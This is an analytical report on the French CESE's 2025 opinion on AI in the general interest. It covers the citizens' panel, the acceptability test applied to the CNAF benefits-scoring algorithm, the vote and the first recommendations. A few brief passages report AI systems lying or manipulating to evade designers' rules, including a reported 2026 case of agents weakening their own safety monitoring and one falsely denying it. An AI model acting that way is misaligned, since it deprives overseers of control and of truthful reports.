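# The French CESE's 2025 opinion on AI in the general interest and its citizens' panel

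## How the Council and ten citizens drew up the opinion

The Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE) is a French constitutional assembly in which trade unions, employers, farmers, environmental groups and other associations advise the government and parliament. On 14 January 2025 it adopted an opinion on artificial intelligence as its contribution to the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The opinion, Meyer and Tordeux Bitker's *Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l’intérêt général* (2025), contains 32 recommendations and a set of conditions for deploying any AI system. Citizens drawn by lot worked on it alongside the councillors for four months. The CESE presented their participation as a strength of the opinion, but one group of its members called it a failure.

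### The CESE and what an opinion can do

The CESE has 175 members, who are chosen for five-year terms by the organisations with seats in the assembly, not by voters. The CESE's president, Thierry Beaudet, put the number of these organisations at 82 in March 2026, according to the CESE's *Compte rendu, Séance du 25 mars 2026* (2026). Members sit in groups, as in a parliament, and the CESE prints each group's statement with the text the assembly has voted on.

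The Council began with economic questions, added social and then environmental ones, and has recently become a place for citizens to take part, according to an information report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. A reform in January 2021 formally gave it this last role.

An opinion (*avis*) is non-binding advice, and the CESE cannot table a bill. A working body usually hears specialists, agrees on a draft by an internal vote and submits it to the full assembly, after which the CESE tracks what the authorities do with the recommendations (CESE, 2023). The CESE's *Une mandature d'innovations et de solutions* (2026), a review of the 2021–2026 term, lists 178 adopted texts and 1,350 recommendations, including the 32 on AI. La Grande Conversation's *Redonner la parole aux Français en remplaçant le CESE par un Conseil* (2026) proposes replacing the CESE with a national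 council for citizens' participation, on the grounds that few people know the CESE and that it achieves too little politically.

### The referral, the rapporteurs and the hearings

The CESE took up the subject on its own initiative, by a decision of its Bureau, the committee that runs the assembly, on 4 June 2024. The CESE (2025) dates its first work on AI to 2019, when it came out for European digital sovereignty, and in September 2024 it adopted a separate opinion on AI and the environment. Since 2019, ChatGPT and similar systems had brought AI into everyday debate. *Comment positionner l'intelligence artificielle à la française ?* (2024), a CESE article from the start of the work, already names the coming Summit as the place to present the conclusions.

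AI doesn't fall under any single standing commission of the CESE, so the Bureau assigned the subject to a temporary commission with members from all of them. Its chair, Thierry Cadart of the trade union CFDT, argued that France could develop AI on a large scale only if people trusted it. The commission's guiding question was under what conditions citizens would find uses of AI acceptable. That wording more or less takes deployment for granted, and some members resisted it, to the point of calling for a moratorium.

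Two councillors drafted the opinion as rapporteurs. Erik Meyer is a federal secretary of SUD-Rail, a railway workers' union. Marianne Tordeux Bitker was director of public affairs at France Digitale, which represents start-ups and their investors.

The commission heard 44 people, including a senator, an official of the European AI Office, the sociologist of work Dominique Méda, a cancer specialist, two members of the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, two union representatives for tax officials and three people from a farming cooperative. Doctolib, the medical appointments company, and the national railway each sent two staff. None of the companies that build large general-purpose models appears on the list, although several recommendations concern them directly.

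### How twelve people got their seats

The CESE (2024) first announced plans to bring in ten to twelve citizens, then settled on twelve, alongside 29 councillors. Meyer and Tordeux Bitker reproduce a detailed account of the recruitment in an annex, as the CESE's rules of procedure require.

A contractor, État d'Esprit – Stratis, recruited the panel according to quotas. These called for six women and six men, with three people from each of four age bands between 18 and 65. Four were to live in towns, four on the edges of towns and four in the countryside, and together they were to cover every region of mainland France. Other quotas covered occupation, from farmers to people without work, and education, from no diploma to five or more years of higher study. The quotas provided no places for people over 65, although they called for one or two pensioners, and none for residents of Corsica or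 the overseas territories.

The draw itself took place between mid-July and mid-August 2024, in four steps:

1. The contractor started from its own file of people who had declared an interest in public consultations. It builds this file through social media campaigns and recruitment in the field.
2. It removed anyone who had already taken part in such an exercise or who did not fit the quotas.
3. It drew names at random from the file, which holds several tens of thousands of people, and sent them an email asking whether they were interested and who they were.
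4. It telephoned those who answered, in random order, and gave a seat to each person who would commit to the work. Once it had filled a profile it stopped calling people who matched it.

Chance played a part only within a pool that people had chosen to enter, and they then had to answer an email and agree by telephone. People who distrust public consultations, or who have never had a free weekday for one, were unlikely to be in that pool. The panel was also too small to be representative, and the CESE says openly that it aimed for diversity instead.

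A panel of this kind can show which worries and hopes occur to a farmer, a pensioner or a student after some weeks of hearings, and whether they change their minds, but not how many people in France share those views. The panel's support for a recommendation is therefore not enough to conclude that French citizens in general support it.

### What the citizens did

The chair and the rapporteurs promised the panel that they would involve its members in setting the direction of the text and drafting it, use working methods that made it easy to speak, leave space in the published opinion for the citizens' own free statements, and include them in promoting the result.

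The work began with three days at the CESE's seat, the Palais d'Iéna in Paris, from 10 to 12 September 2024. The programme included an exhibition on the future of work, a play about AI from the research institute Inria, a group reading of background papers and a foresight workshop. On the third afternoon, the citizens joined their first commission meeting. The annex describes them as present from the very start, but it also mentions an earlier foresight workshop on 28 May, before the contractor had recruited anyone.

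From then on the citizens received the same documents as the councillors. They could question the people who came to the hearings and suggest others to invite. The commission changed some of its habits for them, splitting into mixed groups of three or four after hearings and going round the table at the first reading so that everyone spoke. A staff member was their contact, and they could join video calls to prepare for the next session. Two outside guarantors, Jacques Commaille and Stéphanie Lacour, monitored the fairness of the process and were available to citizens who ran into difficulty.

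The drafting stage was harder to prepare for, and the CESE set aside a separate day to train the citizens for it. In the morning the commission explained how a text moves through two readings. In the afternoon the citizens practised writing and defending amendments to an invented text. At the second reading they could propose real amendments on the same footing as councillors. The rules reserve the vote on the resulting text for councillors, so the citizens cast only a consultative vote when the commission finished its draft. Under the procedure the CESE attaches the result of that consultative vote to the opinion, but the account of the panel gives no figures. One panel member, Habiba from Marseille, says in her statement that she voted in favour.

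Citizens' attendance at the working meetings was 94%. That is high for apparently unpaid work spread over an autumn, but the figure may be misleading because the panel shrank.

In September 2024 the CESE announced a panel of twelve citizens from twelve regions, and the annex also gives the number as twelve. The final text lists ten members, and in its January press release the CESE (2025) referred to ten citizens drawn by lot. Neither the press release nor the annex explains what happened to the other two. If they left early, attendance across all twelve seats could not have been above about 83%, so either they left late or the 94% attendance figure covers only those who stayed. Judging by first names, four women and six men remained, which suggests that both missing members were women and that the panel lost the gender balance its quotas had given it.

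### What the citizens wrote

As it had promised, the CESE published all ten free statements in an annex. They are the best evidence of what the panel thought, partly because they show how much the citizens disagreed.

Frédéric M. thought it was a delusion that anyone could regulate AI. He wanted France and Europe to help their own developers grow, and complained that the opinion included little of this more liberal view. Maud, a 29-year-old farmer from Picardy, was fairly pleased with the recommendations and more hostile to AI than when she arrived. Martine, from Indre-et-Loire, moved from being slightly against AI to supporting it on certain conditions, though she wondered whether the recommendations would be obsolete within a year. Jonathan, who manages his own investments, found the passages on bias too alarmist and the language too hard for non-experts. Hicham felt that the text reflected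 his general view and called the collaboration a success.

Some of the citizens brought proposals. Habiba had thought well of the data centre in Marseille until she learned at the hearings how much water and electricity data centres use. She suggested sending a personal letter to every resident of an area where a company plans to build one, and perhaps holding a local vote. Recommendation 5, on data centres, includes impact studies and published consumption figures, but not the letter or the vote.

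The citizens' own views are much harder to identify in the body of the opinion. The citizens chose to add ten boxes headed "Recommandation de citoyennes et citoyens", but they meant them as short, simple summaries of each part, and nine of the ten are written in the Council's name, with phrases such as "the CESE recommends". The box on fundamental rights calls for strict controls and proactive regulation. Martine's personal statement contains the same passage almost word for word, with "we need" in place of "the CESE proposes", and there is no way to tell whether she wrote the box or borrowed from it. The box cannot be the view of the whole panel, because Frédéric M. thought regulation a delusion. The boxes omit such disagreements, which are what make the free statements worth reading.

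### The quarrel over the panel and the timetable

The Environment and Nature group, whose members either abstained or voted against the opinion, judged the citizens' participation most harshly. In its statement, which Meyer and Tordeux Bitker print with those of the other groups, it called the participation a failure and said "we" had not managed to involve the citizens properly. The group had members on the commission, so it was speaking from experience and taking some of the blame, but it gave no examples.

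Other groups saw it differently. Agir autrement, Tordeux Bitker's group, said that the ten citizens had shown the value of bringing civil society together, and the associations' group thanked them in particular. Several of the citizens wrote that they were proud of the work or had enjoyed it. These statements are some evidence against the charge of failure, but the two people who left wrote nothing, and they might have had the most to say about it.

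Nearly everything in the annex concerns access, such as who received which documents and who could speak and when, so it does not establish how much the citizens influenced the opinion. A count of the amendments they tabled, and of those the commission accepted, would show this far better than the attendance rate, but the annex does not include one. The CESE commissioned an outside evaluation from a research firm, Agence Phare, with observation of meetings, group interviews and a questionnaire on the citizens' opinions at three points in the process. The annex describes the plan for this evaluation but gives none of its findings.

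The CGT, a large trade union whose members abstained, complained instead that the wish to lend the Summit the CESE's civic backing had shaped the final text more than anything else. The CESE clearly wrote with the Summit in mind. It announced the opinion's adoption in an article headed *La contribution de la société civile au Sommet pour l'action* (2025), which has a section on the citizens' place in the commission. It is harder to say whether this distorted the content, because any body that wants to influence a summit has to finish before it opens, and meeting that deadline need not change its conclusions.

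A tight schedule does limit how carefully people can reach conclusions, and the critics were not the only ones to raise this concern. The student and youth group said it abstained because the schedule had left too little time to build expertise and hold all the necessary debates. Meyer's own group, Alternatives sociales et écologiques, voted for the opinion but also found the time too short. Even Agir autrement, which praised the citizens, called the schedule very tight. Saïd K., a member of the panel, regretted that the commission had not had time to develop its thinking on regulation, a word he said came up many times in the debates. The commission had barely eighteen weeks between the citizens' first day and the final vote to cover rights, the environment, European industry, work, public services, education, health and disability. The complaint seems fair, and the lack of time was harder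 on newcomers than on councillors who already knew the subject or at least the procedure.

### Other ways of asking citizens

The CESE has a larger instrument, the citizens' convention, which it reserves for questions that are prominent in public debate, according to its *Conventions citoyennes*. AI would surely have qualified. *Les temps de l'enfant* (Charbonnier, 2025), written while Charbonnier worked in the CESE's participation department, describes a recent convention on how children's time is organised. Its 133 citizens deliberated for 21 days and published a report with twenty proposals. A convention takes more time, but its members sign their own conclusions, so readers know which sentences are theirs.

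Ahead of the Summit, the French civic participation platform Make.org ran an online consultation in which people could submit short proposals and vote on those of others. It reached far more people than a commission can seat, but had no quotas to balance the participants and no months of hearings. Make.org's founder, Axel Dauchez, was among the 44 people who spoke to the CESE's commission.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Summit, the CESE and the Conseil national du numérique, a government advisory body on digital affairs, held a morning of discussion on citizens' participation in the development of AI. The panel's members had been promised a part in promoting the opinion, and the CESE's programme lists one of them, Martine D., among the opening speakers, beside Beaudet and the minister for AI, Clara Chappaz.

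The CESE had tried the mixed format before the AI commission, when twelve citizens joined a commission on young people's engagement in democracy, as its *Accueil des Citoyens dans la CT participation démocratique* records. It used a different format for a resolution on French society in 2050, adopted in March 2026. It drew 35 people from among volunteers, this time including the overseas territories, and brought them together for two days in February. They did not sit on the commission, but they worked through its scenarios, added AI and technology to the list of themes they had been given, and voted on eight priorities. Two of them then presented the results to the full assembly, and the CESE attached a summary of the panel's discussions to the resolution as a separate document.

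## The test of acceptability and the vote on it

The commission set out to find the conditions under which citizens would accept AI, and the CESE gives its answer in the introduction to the opinion. Its framework applies to any deployment of an AI solution, system or infrastructure, so it covers a data centre as well as a chatbot. It has three conditions:

1. Before deployment, public authorities and the social partners (unions and employers' organisations) analyse whether the system is useful to society, and they exercise democratic control over it. They judge it on four dimensions: compatibility with planetary limits, which are nine scientifically defined thresholds of environmental pressure; social progress; economic stakes; and respect for fundamental rights, individual freedoms and real equality for everyone.
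2. Citizens can choose democratically, in all circumstances, whether to accept the use of a system or the installation of infrastructure. They can also give up an AI system after adopting it.
3. Evaluation is possible over the short, medium and long term, which requires transparent and explainable technology. If a system misses the main objectives that people have set collectively, it should be possible to reverse the deployment.

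In its press release, the CESE described the test slightly differently. It called the four dimensions inseparable, a word the introduction does not use, and left out real equality. It also reduced evaluation to transparency and explainability, omitting the possibility of going back.

"Economic stakes" is an odd item in the list. A system can respect rights or planetary limits and bring social progress, but economic stakes are only a subject to think about. The CESE does not explain whether a system has to create jobs, save public money or strengthen European firms to pass.

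### The family benefits algorithm

An algorithm used by the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), the national family benefits fund, is a good test of these conditions. It was already before the courts when the CESE voted. The algorithm scores claimants' files to help the fund's local offices, known as CAF, choose whom to check for overpayments, whether from fraud or mistakes.

On 15 October 2024 fifteen organisations challenged it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The first of them was La Quadrature du Net, which the commission had also heard. The CGT mentioned the case when it explained why it had abstained in the vote on the opinion.

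The claimants object to the extent of the surveillance and to discrimination, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). They argue, among other things, that the algorithm discriminates directly by sex because it targets single-parent families, most of them headed by women. In the minutes of its ethics committee, CNAF (2025) answered that it had excluded sensitive variables such as gender and nationality from the start. That removes the crudest kind of discrimination, but a model with no variable for sex can still put women at a disadvantage through their family situation.

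On social usefulness, the algorithm would probably respect planetary limits, since scoring files takes far less computing than generating text or images. Its economic case is also fairly good. Errors can leave claimants underpaid or overpaid, but CNAF aims the model at overpayments because, as it told its committee, 90% of underpayments are corrected over time, against 40% of overpayments. The algorithm's contribution to social progress is more doubtful, because the checks are meant to find money that people owe, not money that the state owes them. The court has to decide whether it respects equality.

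So the algorithm may well recover public money and also treat single mothers unfairly, and the CESE has no rule for such a conflict. If "inseparable" means that a system must pass on all four dimensions, a finding of discrimination would make the algorithm unacceptable, however much money CNAF recovers. If it means that someone weighs the four together, large savings could outweigh some unfairness. The CESE also sets no thresholds, including for how much unequal treatment is too much.

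The test also doesn't specify which body decides. "Public authorities and the social partners" might mean a ministry, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. On a loose reading, CNAF, itself a public body, could approve its own algorithm after talking to unions and employers, and benefit claimants would have no say.

CNAF did carry out something close to a prior analysis internally. Its ethics committee discussed a new version of the model in autumn 2025, before the offices began to use it in January 2026. A working group of the committee concluded that CNAF had to demonstrate that its models do not discriminate (CNAF, 2025). The CESE's framework has no such rule on the burden of proof. It needs one, because outsiders can rarely prove that a system discriminates when they cannot see how it works.

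Citizens' choice is the hardest condition to apply here. An individual right to refuse scoring would make little sense, because people committing fraud would use it to avoid detection. The CESE's press release interprets the right to give up AI in public services as a duty to keep human reception and support. This helps people who can't manage a website, but it doesn't affect the use of algorithms in the back office.

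The choice that remains is collective, and people need information to make it. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), CNAF had refused to disclose the code of the algorithm in use and published the code of the new version only on 15 January 2026. Five days later, it was still defending the secrecy of its current code in court (La Quadrature du Net, 2026).

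In evaluating the old model, CNAF's working group found that 37% of the files with scores of 0.9 or more went a year without a check. It took this as a sign that decisions to check were not automatic, though the other 63% were checked. The group wanted to repeat the evaluation after the new model had been in use for some months.

The CESE ties withdrawing an algorithm to missed objectives. An algorithm that found overpayments efficiently but discriminated would meet its objective, so on this basis there would be no reason to withdraw it unless someone had written equal treatment into the objectives beforehand. The CESE wants people to set these objectives "collectively" but gives no further detail.

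Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, bringing the total to 25, and the CGT and the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, have also made submissions. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union. They rely on an internal CNAF study from 2025 in which, they say, CNAF recognised discriminatory effects. CNAF's change of model does not necessarily make the challenge pointless, since a CNAF study the claimants filed in December covers both the old and new versions, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). The union federation Solidaires (2026) reported that the court had told the claimants the written phase would close at the end of January 2026, and that they expected a public hearing that spring.

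The CESE may have meant its framework mainly as a set of questions for public debate, because it also invites citizens to draw up their own. The framework works rather well for that purpose, and the dispute over the CAF algorithm touches on almost all of its questions. But the CESE also writes that every deployment must go through the framework, which makes little sense unless somebody can refuse a deployment.

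### The account of AI behind the test

The opinion opens with an eleven-page explanation of AI. Meyer and Tordeux Bitker describe how a generative system breaks text into fragments called tokens, is trained to predict the next one, and uses the resulting probabilities to produce its answers. They made one of the diagrams by pasting their own text into an AI tool. Another diagram, which shows the industry's layers from chips to applications, comes from a report by France Digitale, where Tordeux Bitker worked.

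The best part of the explanation concerns politics. The CESE argues that AI results from choices made by the people who select the data and write the programs, and that it can reproduce and amplify the inequalities of the society it comes from. Adrien Basdevant, a lawyer, told the commission that AI has biases, as the human brain does, and that what matters is whether their effects are acceptable. That is the right question to ask about the CAF algorithm, and it is easy to see how the framework grew out of it.

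The technical part is weaker. Under the heading "L'IA n'est pas intelligente" ("AI is not intelligent"), the CESE asserts that generative AI only calculates the probability of one token after another. It also claims that AI lacks common sense and cannot cope with anything new or unforeseen, relying on a 2019 book by the philosopher Gaspard Koenig, published three years before ChatGPT. The description of token prediction is broadly correct, but it doesn't follow that such a system can't solve new problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

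The CESE also wrongly defines alignment as the fit between a user's request and the machine's language, as if better prompts were the remedy. Researchers use the word for the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend.

Yet in the next item of the same list it warns that AI systems can "lie" or manipulate to get round their designers' rules, and that they are hard for humans to control because they can evolve autonomously. This describes the alignment problem without naming it. The warning has held up far better than the definition. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

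None of the 32 recommendations addresses loss of control. The closest is the first, which would have the European AI Office arrange regular independent audits, but its purpose is transparency. The framework doesn't address loss of control either, because a deployment can be reversed only if people can still withdraw the system. CNAF can switch off a scoring model, but people may not be able to withdraw the systems the CESE warns about.

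### The argument over a moratorium

During the hearings, the commission's members wavered between urging France and Europe to catch up, asking for stricter rules, calling for a general reflection on which uses should have priority, and putting each new AI system on probation. Some wanted a moratorium.

The majority judged a moratorium unrealistic because of the democratic and geopolitical stakes. In its view, Europe can protect its social and environmental values only if it has technology of its own. In the CESE's *Déclaration du groupe des Associations* (2025), the associations' group said stopping was out of the question because, if France stopped alone, others who care much less about democracy and equality would carry on.

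The minority considered a moratorium essential, above all because of the risks to planetary limits. In the CESE's *Déclaration du groupe CGT* (2025), the union reported strong demand for one within the commission. Its other reasons for alarm included the power of a few technology companies and the use of AI to support the far right and destabilise democracies.

The Environment and Nature group cited two open letters from 2023. One, from May, compared the risk of human extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear weapons. The group described the other as a call by 33,000 scientists to halt new models until regulation was in place. This description simplified the letter somewhat. The Future of Life Institute, which published it, asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and many of the signatories were not scientists.

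Both sides conflated training ever more powerful models with using AI in France. The majority's argument about rivals is strong against a French halt to training, which would have changed little elsewhere, but it has almost no force against a halt to particular uses, since no foreign competitor gains anything if CNAF stops scoring its claimants. The letters were about the most powerful models, so they give little support to a moratorium on every use of AI in France.

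The Environment and Nature group opened its statement with a more practical idea. It wanted the CESE to start by separating uses with real collective benefits, as in medicine or research, from those that endanger democracy and fundamental rights. The CESE did a little of this in its press release, calling AI's usefulness indisputable in medical research and for disabled people's access, but less evident in public services and at work. A proper list of this kind would have helped more with the CAF algorithm than the four dimensions do.

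The idea of a probationary period also deserved more attention. The CESE seems to have kept only the possibility of reversing a deployment. A probationary period ends on a known date, when somebody has to decide whether to continue, whereas under the CESE's framework an unsatisfactory system can stay in place until someone manages to reopen the question.

### The vote

The CESE adopted the opinion by 102 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions, according to its *Assemblée plénière* (2025). The CESE's press release gives 99 votes in favour, but this is almost certainly wrong, because the opinion lists every voter by name and 102 are in favour.

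| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entreprises (employers) | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| CFDT (union) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Associations | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Agriculture | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Craft trades and liberal professions | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Families | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Agir autrement | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CGT-FO (union) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternatives sociales et écologiques | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Overseas territories | 4 | 0 | 0 |
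| Health and citizenship | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| UNSA (union) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Members without a group | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| CFTC (union) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CFE-CGC (union) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperatives | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CGT (union) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Students and youth | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Environment and Nature | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The employers cast the largest block of votes in favour, though they did not agree with every recommendation. In the CESE's *Déclaration du groupe Entreprises* (2025), they cited Mario Draghi's report on Europe's economy to argue that Europe must invest more, target its investment better and regulate less. They welcomed the proposals on research funding and harmonising business law.

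Meyer's group, Alternatives sociales et écologiques, voted for the same text because it wanted a strict framework. It feared that without one, AI would only raise the profits of an economic elite. The group called the opinion the product of intense negotiation and compromise. The lack of thresholds probably made this compromise possible. A group that wants fewer rules and a group that wants strict limits can both accept "economic stakes" and "planetary limits" as things to consider, as long as they don't have to rank them.

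Other supporters, including the CFDT, the families' group and the craft trades, praised the balance between risks and benefits. The overseas group voted in favour but regretted that the commission had not taken up its suggestion to treat AI as a means of developing its territories.

Many of those who voted for the opinion believed that AI would spread whatever they did. Agir autrement wrote that this would happen "with or without us", the craft trades called the rise of AI inevitable, and the associations thought it far too late to ask whether to deploy it. This view is hard to reconcile with a framework in which citizens are free to refuse AI, even after adopting it. Perhaps these groups meant that France can't stop AI in general but can still turn down a particular system, though none of them said so.

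The ten votes against all came from the Environment and Nature group. The group was disappointed by the citizens' panel and objected to the haste. It also said that most of the recommendations were wishful thinking and that the opinion did nothing to make it possible to respect planetary limits. It took the danger of uncontrolled systems more seriously than the CESE did, and spoke of AI systems that break their designers' rules by lying, betraying and hacking.

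The CGT said it fully shared this group's statement but abstained, the only union group to do so. It said its abstention was in no way neutral. It recognised the philosophy of its own proposals in the text but saw no real will to apply them in companies. The student and youth group said it abstained out of caution and did not wish to block the opinion. It asked who would benefit from the productivity that AI brings.

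The two councillors who had drafted the CESE's opinion on AI and the environment a few months earlier also split. Gilles Vermot Desroches, who spoke for the employers, voted in favour, while Fabienne Tatot, who spoke for the CGT, abstained.

It is unclear whether the government ever replied formally to the opinion.

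## Recommendations on rights, the environment and European autonomy

The first 12 of the 32 recommendations deal with AI in general, covering people's rights, the environment and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The Environment and Nature group said most of the recommendations were not operable. This is fairly easy to check, because an operable recommendation names who must act, which legal or financial instrument they should use, and a date or another measure.

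| Recommendation | Who must act | Instrument | Date or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | European AI Office, for audits | EU regulation | None |
| 2. Diverse data | Not named | Public purchasing, for synthetic data | None |
| 3. Personal data | National data protection authorities | EU data protection law | None |
| 4. Equality for women | Public authorities | Campaigns, stronger legal remedies | None |
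| 5. Data centres | Not named | Impact studies | Before any new centre |
| 6. Planning AI | The state | National low-carbon strategy | The next strategy |
| 7. Frugal AI | Not named | A label | None |
| 8. Public purchasing | Not named | Purchasing rules | None |
| 9. Research funding | EU member states | EU long-term budget | From 2028 |
| 10. Business law | EU institutions | Harmonised law | None |
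| 11. Competition | AI Office and a French authority | Competition law | None |
| 12. Talent | Public authorities and companies | Training, pay benchmarks | None |

Only recommendations 6 and 9 have an entry in every column, and recommendation 5 lacks only an addressee. So the group was mostly right about these twelve, although several of the vague ones still point to real problems.

### Rights and the AI Act

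The CESE began with documented harm. When Global Witness tested job advertisements on Facebook, 92% of the people the algorithm targeted for a secretary's job were women, and 85% of those it targeted for an airline pilot's job were men. Meyer and Tordeux Bitker also describe a test of facial recognition systems from companies including Microsoft and IBM. The systems' error rates were 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, and were highest for Black women.

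The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already covered some of this. It works like product safety law, in that a company has to meet certain duties before it sells an AI system, and the duties depend on how risky the use is. There are four levels:

- The Act bans uses with an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, toys that encourage children to behave dangerously, and most live facial recognition in public places.
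- High-risk uses fall into eight fields, including employment, education, policing and access to public benefits. Makers need a CE mark, and they have to use suitable data, keep records and make the system clear enough for users to interpret its results.
- Low-risk systems deal directly with people, as chatbots do, and their makers owe users information and transparency.
- For minimal risks there are only voluntary codes of conduct.

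Companies that make generative models have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training data, but they resist it by invoking trade secrets. Adrien Basdevant, the lawyer who spoke to the commission about bias, said rival models differ less in their code than in which parts of the internet the companies collected and how they weighted them. In Recommendation 1, the CESE therefore asks for fuller documentation of where data comes from, how companies gathered it and what biases it may contain.

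Under the same recommendation, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, would set up regular independent audits with public results. This is the best idea in the group, and such audits would have helped the claimants against the family benefits algorithm. The rest of the recommendation is weaker. The CESE wants clear explanations of how algorithms reach decisions, but it admits that few AI systems are explainable now. It also wants developers to write equality "into the code itself", which means little for a system that learns its behaviour from data.

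Recommendation 2 relies on synthetic data, which an AI model generates after training on real data. Synthetic data can protect privacy, and it gives smaller companies training data if they can't afford access to fresh material. But a model that has learned from biased records tends to produce more of them. The CESE warns of this, then recommends "unbiased" synthetic data without saying how to make it. The hard part is deciding what an unbiased set of, say, hiring records looks like.

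Recommendation 3 concerns posts and other personal data that companies take from the web to train AI. The CESE cites the data broker Acxiom, now LiveRamp, which in 2023 held more than 3,000 data points on each of 2.5 billion people. It asks the data protection authority in every EU country to clarify how companies may use personal data and how people can have it corrected. As a French advisory body, the CESE has no authority over independent regulators in the 26 other countries. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, was the obvious body to address. It had issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024, a month before the CESE's.

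In Recommendation 4, the CESE calls for a strategy to make AI serve equality between women and men, with awareness campaigns, teaching in schools and stronger legal action against people who steal images for pornography. Deepfakes are synthetic images or recordings of real people. According to the CESE, 96% of them are fake nudes, and women are the targets in 99% of cases. A French law of May 2024 had already introduced fines, but the CESE found that few people knew of the rules and that the authorities applied them poorly.

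The EU has since adopted a stronger measure on this last point than the CESE asked for, though nothing links it to the CESE. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

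The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for stand-alone systems, including ones used in hiring, education, credit and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope. Until the hiring rules apply, a woman whom a recruitment system wrongly rejects can still rely on ordinary discrimination law, but the system's maker does not have to keep the records or carry out the data checks that would help her prove discrimination.

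Two smaller changes are closer to what the CESE wanted. The Omnibus expands the AI Office's enforcement role and widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Companies need such data because they can hardly test whether a model treats women worse without knowing which people in the data are women. The larger enforcement role still falls short of regular audits with public results. The CESE had asked the EU to build on the Act, but so far the EU has made small additions to it and delayed the part that would protect most people.

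### AI's footprint

The CESE took its main environmental figures from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, and Arcep, the telecoms regulator. They estimated that digital technology made up 2.5% of France's carbon footprint in 2020, or 17.2 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Phones, computers and other devices accounted for 79% of this and data centres for 16%. If existing trends continued, the total would reach 25 million tonnes by 2030.

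These figures were soon out of date. ADEME's early 2025 update put the share at 4.4% for 2022, or 29.5 million tonnes, already above the projection for 2030. Data centres made up 46% of the new total. Much of the increase came from counting data centres abroad that serve French users, so it doesn't mean emissions grew by 70% in two years. But the older figures had made data centres, where most AI runs, look like a minor source of emissions.

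Data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the total. In 2025, the International Energy Agency expected this to more than double by 2030. The grid operator RTE had forecast that data centres in France would use up to 28 terawatt-hours in 2035. The CESE thought 50 or even 70 possible, about as much as the whole Paris region uses now, but it doesn't explain how it got those numbers.

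The CESE's claim that a request to ChatGPT takes up to ten times as much energy as a Google search is now outdated. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, slightly less than the 0.3 it had once given for a search. The growth in AI's electricity use comes from the large number of requests, longer tasks and training.

France's low-carbon electricity greatly reduces emissions from AI. According to the CESE, training GPT-3 would emit about 93 tonnes of CO2 equivalent in France and 858 in India. But low-carbon electricity does not reduce the water that a data centre needs on site. One Digital Realty data centre in Paris uses 295,000 cubic metres a year, more than 6,000 times as much as an average resident, and the prefecture has demanded reductions. In Marseille, the same company cools three data centres with water that enters at 15.5°C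 and flows on towards the Mediterranean at about 27°C. A public inquiry in 2018 had raised concerns about algae and warming of the sea when the water was expected to leave at 21.5°C.

The Marseille case is the best argument for recommendation 5. The CESE wants environmental and social impact studies before anyone builds a data centre, covering the centre's whole life cycle and likely local conflicts over resources. Such studies are forecasts, and in Marseille the forecast was wrong by more than five degrees. It is therefore important that the CESE also wants data centres' actual water and electricity use published.

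Recommendation 7 supports a voluntary standard for frugal AI from AFNOR, the French standards body. The standard, which 150 contributors drew up in six months, contains methods for calculating a system's footprint and good practices for reducing it. The CESE wants to turn it into a label. To earn the label, a provider would first have to show that no solution using fewer resources would meet the same need. This criterion is demanding and good, since many websites use a chatbot where a search box would do. But the CESE doesn't say who would award the label or check the evidence, and companies with wasteful products would not apply.

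An earlier, separate CESE opinion from September 2024, *Impacts de l'intelligence artificielle* (Tatot and Vermot Desroches 2024), found that AI's use of electricity, water, metals and land was clearly growing but still marginal in the total. AI could also help the environment, for instance by forecasting air pollution or managing the heating of buildings. The opinion made nine recommendations. France should raise the issue of AI's environmental footprint internationally, with an event modelled on the 2015 Paris climate conference. Public research money should go to frugal AI and to AI with a directly environmental purpose, because companies already have reasons to pay for efficiency. AI companies should disclose the resources they use, so that an "Ecoscore" could help people choose the systems that use the fewest resources, and users should be able to switch off AI functions in their apps.

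The others concerned training for engineers, compatible data systems, the design of devices, and data centres. New centres should be built on previously developed land, reuse their waste heat and take part in the European sustainability rating. The siting rule and the off switch are more concrete than most of what the CESE proposed four months later, and it is a pity that it didn't repeat them in the second opinion.

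### Keeping to the planetary limits

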